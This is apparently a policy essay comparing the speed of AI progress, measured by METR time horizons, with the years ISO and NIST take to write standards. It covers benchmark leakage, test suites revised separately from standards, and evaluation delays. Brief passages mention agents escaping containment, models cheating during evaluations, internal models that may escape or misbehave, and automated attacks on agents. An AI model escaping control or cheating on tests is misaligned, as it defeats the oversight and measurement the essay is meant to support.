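| From an approved proposal to an ISO standard | 3 years | 10 | About 1,000 times |
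| Longest usual gap between reviews of a standard | 5 years | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

The five-year gap is the usual maximum, according to the AI Standards Hub, which expects fast-changing technologies such as AI to need something different.

Small errors in the doubling time compound over several years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a 10% change could put growth over three years anywhere from 550-fold to 2,200-fold. At seven months per doubling, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, growth over three years would be only about 35-fold.

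Forecasting even one year ahead is hard. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best models would manage 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March the software forecasts already looked much too conservative, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The January forecast may have been about right, although the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable.

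### What a time horizon measures

METR calls this task length a time horizon. It measures task difficulty and has little to do with how long an AI agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

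An agent with a two-hour horizon may have a much better than even chance on some two-hour tasks and a much worse one on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The human completion times come from people new to the project. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously.

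A thousandfold increase in task length also does not mean a thousandfold increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Lengthening the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

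AI performance in real work may lag well behind the curve. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, those gaps represent about a year and a half of progress. Naam tested other people's extrapolations, not METR's measurements, but the comparison is a good reason not to plan a standard around the curve alone.

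A standard does not necessarily become obsolete when AI systems can complete longer tasks. Ranking an emergency call takes a dispatcher a minute or two, and a model that can also write software for 27 hours still has to understand a caller with a bad phone line. A test of how accurately models rank noisy calls would remain useful as long as people make such calls. A standard for containing agents is more likely to become obsolete, because an agent that can work through longer tasks has more chances to find a way out.

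### Checking the three-year figure

ISO's data roughly support its claim that a standard takes about three years. According to ISO (2024), its committees had 4,104 projects in progress at the end of 2023 and had published 1,465 documents that year. If projects started and finished at the same rate, dividing the first number by the second would give the average time per project, 2.8 years. But committees registered 1,879 new projects in 2023, more than they published. Dividing by that number instead gives 2.2 years, so the average is probably between 2.2 and 2.8 years.

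Information technology was faster, at 2.2 years (671 active projects divided by 306 publications), or seven doublings instead of ten. The figures include technical reports and other documents that are easier to finish than a contested standard on AI testing.

ISO's planning chart counts time from when a committee approves a project, so the three years leave out the research and the vote on the proposal. After the technical debate ends, the chart allows about five months for the final vote and publication, which is longer than one doubling.

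Much of the remaining time is waiting time built into the rules. Under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), a new working group has up to 12 weeks to hold its first meeting, and members get six weeks to name their experts. Deadlines also slip. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the AI management standard known as 42001, was due on 26 August 2023 but was published on 17 December, according to its registry entry.

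Committees can go much faster. A training chart in Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II* shows a shortest path of nine months, in which a proposal goes straight to a vote on a finished draft. This requires someone to submit a text good enough to skip the drafting stages, as NIST hopes to do with its zero drafts. Even nine months is two and a half doublings, so faster committees would help with a standard's principles but could not keep a list of test questions up to date.

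### What ages quickly and what does not

| Content of a standard | How fast it ages | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of robustness, resilience and so on | Slowly | They describe the service people need, whatever provides it |
| Rules for reporting uncertainty | Slowly | The formulas work for any model |
| Documentation templates | Slowly | New kinds of system need a few new entries |
| Incident procedures | Slowly | Somebody still has to notice, contain and report the fault |
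| Limits based on users' needs | Slowly | A stroke is as urgent as it was ten years ago |
| Limits based on the best current models | Quickly | The best models change every few months |
| Sets of test tasks | Quickly | They leak or become too easy |
| Lists of known attacks | Quickly | Attackers change them once defences work |

A limit based on what a task requires can last longer than one meant to single out unusually capable models. If a city requires its system to rank 95% of stroke calls correctly, that figure has a medical basis and can stand for years. If a government decides that any model above a certain score on a hacking test needs extra scrutiny, ordinary models may exceed that score within a year. The government would then have to examine nearly every model or raise the limit.

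CAISI's own tests show how quickly benchmarks become outdated. Its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026 lists six benchmarks as "historical", including the hacking tests Cybench and CVE-Bench and the knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam. CAISI had described all six in its report on DeepSeek's models less than ten months earlier. One of the mathematics tests it still uses is now almost useless for comparing good models, since all five models in the assessment scored between 97% and 100%.

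SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, lasted slightly longer. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. The company withdrew its support 18 months later, in February 2026, because its problems had leaked and many of the automated tests it audited rejected correct solutions. If, on the day of the benchmark's release, a committee had approved work on a standard requiring it, and that work had taken the usual three years, the standard would appear in August 2027, 18 months after OpenAI withdrew its support.

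CAISI was still using SWE-bench Verified five months after OpenAI's announcement, alongside PortBench, its own unpublished coding test. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. The two benchmarks test somewhat different skills, so leaked answers may not explain all of the difference between these gaps. But a buyer who saw only the public scores would have thought the models were much closer than they looked on new tasks. The advantage of keeping an old test is that evaluators can compare new models with those nobody runs any more.

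### A stable standard with a changing test

The usual remedy is to keep the test tasks separate from the standard. The standard defines the property, how to run the test and how to report the result, and refers to a set of tasks that a named organisation revises on a schedule. If the organisation revised the set every six months, task length would grow about threefold between editions, compared with a thousandfold over three years.

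NIST has long updated its lists of approved encryption algorithms separately from its standard for testing cryptographic modules, the chips and programs that handle a product's encryption. Federal agencies that protect sensitive information with encryption generally have to use modules tested by an accredited laboratory and validated by NIST and its Canadian partner. The standard for these tests, FIPS 140-2, came out in 2001, and NIST did not issue a replacement until 2019. In the meantime, it kept updating the annexes that list approved algorithms, so it could retire a weak cipher without revising the standard itself. The replacement, FIPS 140-3, takes most of its requirements from an ISO/IEC standard and also leaves the lists to separate NIST documents.

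A drawback of this precedent is that manufacturers have often waited more than a year for NIST to validate a module. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw during that time, an agency may have to choose between a validated old version and a safer new one. AI developers update their models far more often, so a certificate that took a year to issue would usually describe a model that few customers still use.

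The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST also runs, fell behind when it had too few staff for the part that needs constant updating. Each software flaw gets an identifier in a format that has barely changed since 1999, and NIST's analysts add details such as severity. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back this analysis because it could not keep up, and within months more than 10,000 flaws were waiting to be analysed. The format still worked, but many entries lacked the details that users relied on. A centre that promised a new test suite every six months would need money for it every year, even when Congress had lost interest.

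### Whoever revises the test

Splitting the document moves power from the committee to whoever maintains the tasks, because changing the tasks can change the results even when the method stays the same. In January 2026, METR replaced the first version of its task suite with a larger one and kept its method. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

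Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above three hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the old tasks, so it would have been exempt. The new tasks raised its horizon by 55%, to about three and a half hours, so the law would have applied without any change to the model or the law. METR had no such law to influence, and it published its changes. A company-funded body could change which models such a law covers by choosing harder tasks, and outsiders would find it hard to prove why it chose them.

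One protection is to run the old and new tasks side by side on the same models and publish both results. CAISI's statistical method, item response theory, makes this fairly easy, because it puts models and tasks on one scale. On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 10% of a batch of equally hard new tasks, its odds would be one to nine, and the difficulty of the tasks would be:

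800 + 400 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 1,180

GPT-5.5 should then solve about 61% of the new tasks. If it solved 85%, they would be measuring something different, or the model might have seen some of them before. The centre should find out why before using the batch.

The method can go wrong if the tasks that link the old and new suites have leaked. A newer model would do too well on those tasks, which would inflate its score. The fresh tasks would then look harder than they are, because a model with a high score failed some of them, and later models would get too much credit for solving them. The centre should therefore guard the linking tasks more carefully than any others.

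The standard can limit the maintainer's discretion by setting in advance when a task is retired, for example once the best models solve it 95% of the time, and by requiring notice before a new edition takes effect. It can also bar people from revising tasks on which their employer's models will be graded. ISO standards already distinguish a dated reference, which fixes one edition of another document, from an undated one, which means the latest edition. An undated reference keeps the test current, but the people who voted for the standard will not have seen the future tests that it requires. A dated reference avoids this by leaving the committee to decide when to adopt a new edition, but the test can become outdated in the meantime. For a contract, a sensible compromise is to fix one edition for the purchase and use the latest edition for each yearly check.

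### How late tests and standards arrive

CAISI's assessments have come out within weeks of a model's release. GLM-5.2 was released on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its work on the model 22 days later and published the assessment on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Release | Published assessment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
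| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

The trend looks good, but the Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary, covered only cyber capabilities and was done with British help. All three models are also Chinese. The centre does not publish its results for the American models that most agencies and companies would buy, so the public delay for those models is indefinite.

The EU's AI Act shows how standards can lag behind the law that relies on them. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and in 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn these into technical detail by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry only in October 2025. That left companies less than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026.

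In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone those rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Under its plan, the rules would start once standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In 2026 both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, backed using those deadlines as fixed start dates instead. The Act lists ranking emergency calls as a high-risk use, so a European city with such a system would get the Act's legal protection 16 months later than planned.

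Fixed start dates for the rules are the better choice. If the rules start only when the standards are ready, companies on the standards committee that dislike the rules have a reason to delay the standards by raising objections. But if the standards are not ready by a fixed date, companies would have to comply with the Act's general wording, which is possible but expensive for small firms.

Even adopting an existing text takes years in Europe. ISO and IEC published their AI management standard in December 2023. The registry entry for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* shows that the European AI committee sent it to enquiry in November 2025. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May 2026, 29 months after the original. The standard covers management procedures and contains no tests that could go out of date.

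### Can a government centre keep up?

Sceptics can build a strong case that a centre like CAISSI will always be behind:

1. Developers release models faster than a small office can test them.
2. The people who could do the testing earn far more in industry.
3. Tests of frontier models need more computing than the centre can afford.
4. Companies decide whether the centre sees a model before release.
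5. Some of the most capable models may never be released at all.

If all this is true, the centre's results will mostly describe models that its readers have stopped worrying about.

Running the tests is the easiest part to speed up. METR makes about 1,000 runs per evaluation, which in theory takes a day but in practice takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. AI already does some of this work. METR uses language models to flag possible cheating, and CAISI uses an automated system to invent new attacks on agents, so that its security test does not depend on a fixed list. ErnestScribbler, working outside METR, had AI write practically all the code for the reanalysis of METR's trend.

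Writing good tests is harder to automate. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This could change soon, since newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A centre should still avoid letting a model write the tests for its own successor, since both may miss the same problems.

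Measuring how long humans take on the same tasks could become the main bottleneck. Paying three people $100 an hour to each attempt 100 tasks that take 27 hours would cost $810,000. A year later, at the current pace, the tasks would have to be ten times as long, and the cost would rise to $8.1 million, more than half of the roughly $15 million that CAISSI has for 2026. METR already relies on estimates for some tasks, and Cotra notes that this is more common for long ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than a year of progress. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task suite at the time. A centre would do better to spend its money on tests with a natural standard of success, such as whether an agent escaped, than on timing people for months.

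Pay has been less of a barrier than the argument implies. The centre has recruited former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and the bills in Congress would make special hiring easier. Keeping staff may be harder than recruiting them. A higher salary would not have kept Collin Burns in his post, since the White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, so a government can build a larger team.

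Choosing tasks carefully can avoid much of the computing. In item response theory, the information a task gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. A task the model solves half the time gives 0.25, and one it solves 97% of the time gives 0.029, so the centre would need almost nine of the easier tasks to learn as much as it would from one well-chosen task. The centre also does not always need its own machines. CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, and ran GLM-5.2 on rented processors to control the set-up. The Energy Department's laboratories could take on larger tests, though the joint programme in the Senate bill has not become law.

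Early access has worked fairly well. CAISI could test American models with their outer safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. But the time is short. If a company used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, and testing took 22 days, as it did for GLM-5.2, eight days would remain for the company to fix a fault and for CAISI to test the repair.

Giving evaluators access also does not guarantee that the public will learn what they found. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a great deal of non-public information about how far AI was speeding up its research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended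 on the redacted material. A government centre could include the same clause in its own agreements, so that readers would at least know when findings relied on evidence they could not see.

The sceptics' strongest point concerns models that stay inside a company. Nearly every arrangement for early access, including the 30 days in the executive order, is timed relative to a release date, which an unreleased model doesn't have. Yet a company can use such a model to write code and run experiments, and the model may escape or misbehave there as easily as anywhere else. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine internal use when a company agrees. California's SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the companies write these themselves. It would be better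 to test on a fixed schedule, with each developer letting the centre test the most capable model its staff were using each quarter. No American centre can require that now, and none of the bills before Congress would change this.

Money and automation can therefore deal with much of the problem of speed, pay and computing, but not with a company's refusal to give the centre access. The sceptics' conclusion is still too broad, because people keep using models long after newer ones appear. A city may keep the same emergency-line system for five years, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it indefinitely. Late results are much less useful to an official deciding on next week's release than to a buyer who will use the system for years.

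### Standardising too early

Hurrying is also risky, because a committee may fix a poor measure in place. Suppliers then design for it, buyers write it into contracts, and everyone with a good score has a reason to oppose a change. In 2025, the time horizon would have been a poor basis for a standard, although it is easy to understand and seems to apply to any model. It would have rewarded work that a program can score and neglected the judgement on which models are weaker. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is tolerable for following a trend but far too large for deciding whether a model exceeds a legal limit.

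Waiting for a perfect measure also carries risk. Without an agreed measure, each supplier will choose the one that makes its product look best, and a city will be unable to compare results. ISO has a middle option, the technical specification, which a committee can publish while a subject is still developing. Members review it after three years, rather than the usual five for a full standard. NIST guidelines are even easier to withdraw, though buyers have less reason to follow them.

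A committee can judge whether a measure is ready by asking separate laboratories to try it, checking whether good scores go with good results in real use, and replacing all the tasks to see what changes. METR's revision was a partial version of this last test because it kept some of the old tasks. GPT-5 still ranked above GPT-4 and below Opus 4.5, but its estimated horizon rose by more than half. This suggests that a buyer could use time horizons to put models in a rough order well before a legislator could safely use them to set a limit.
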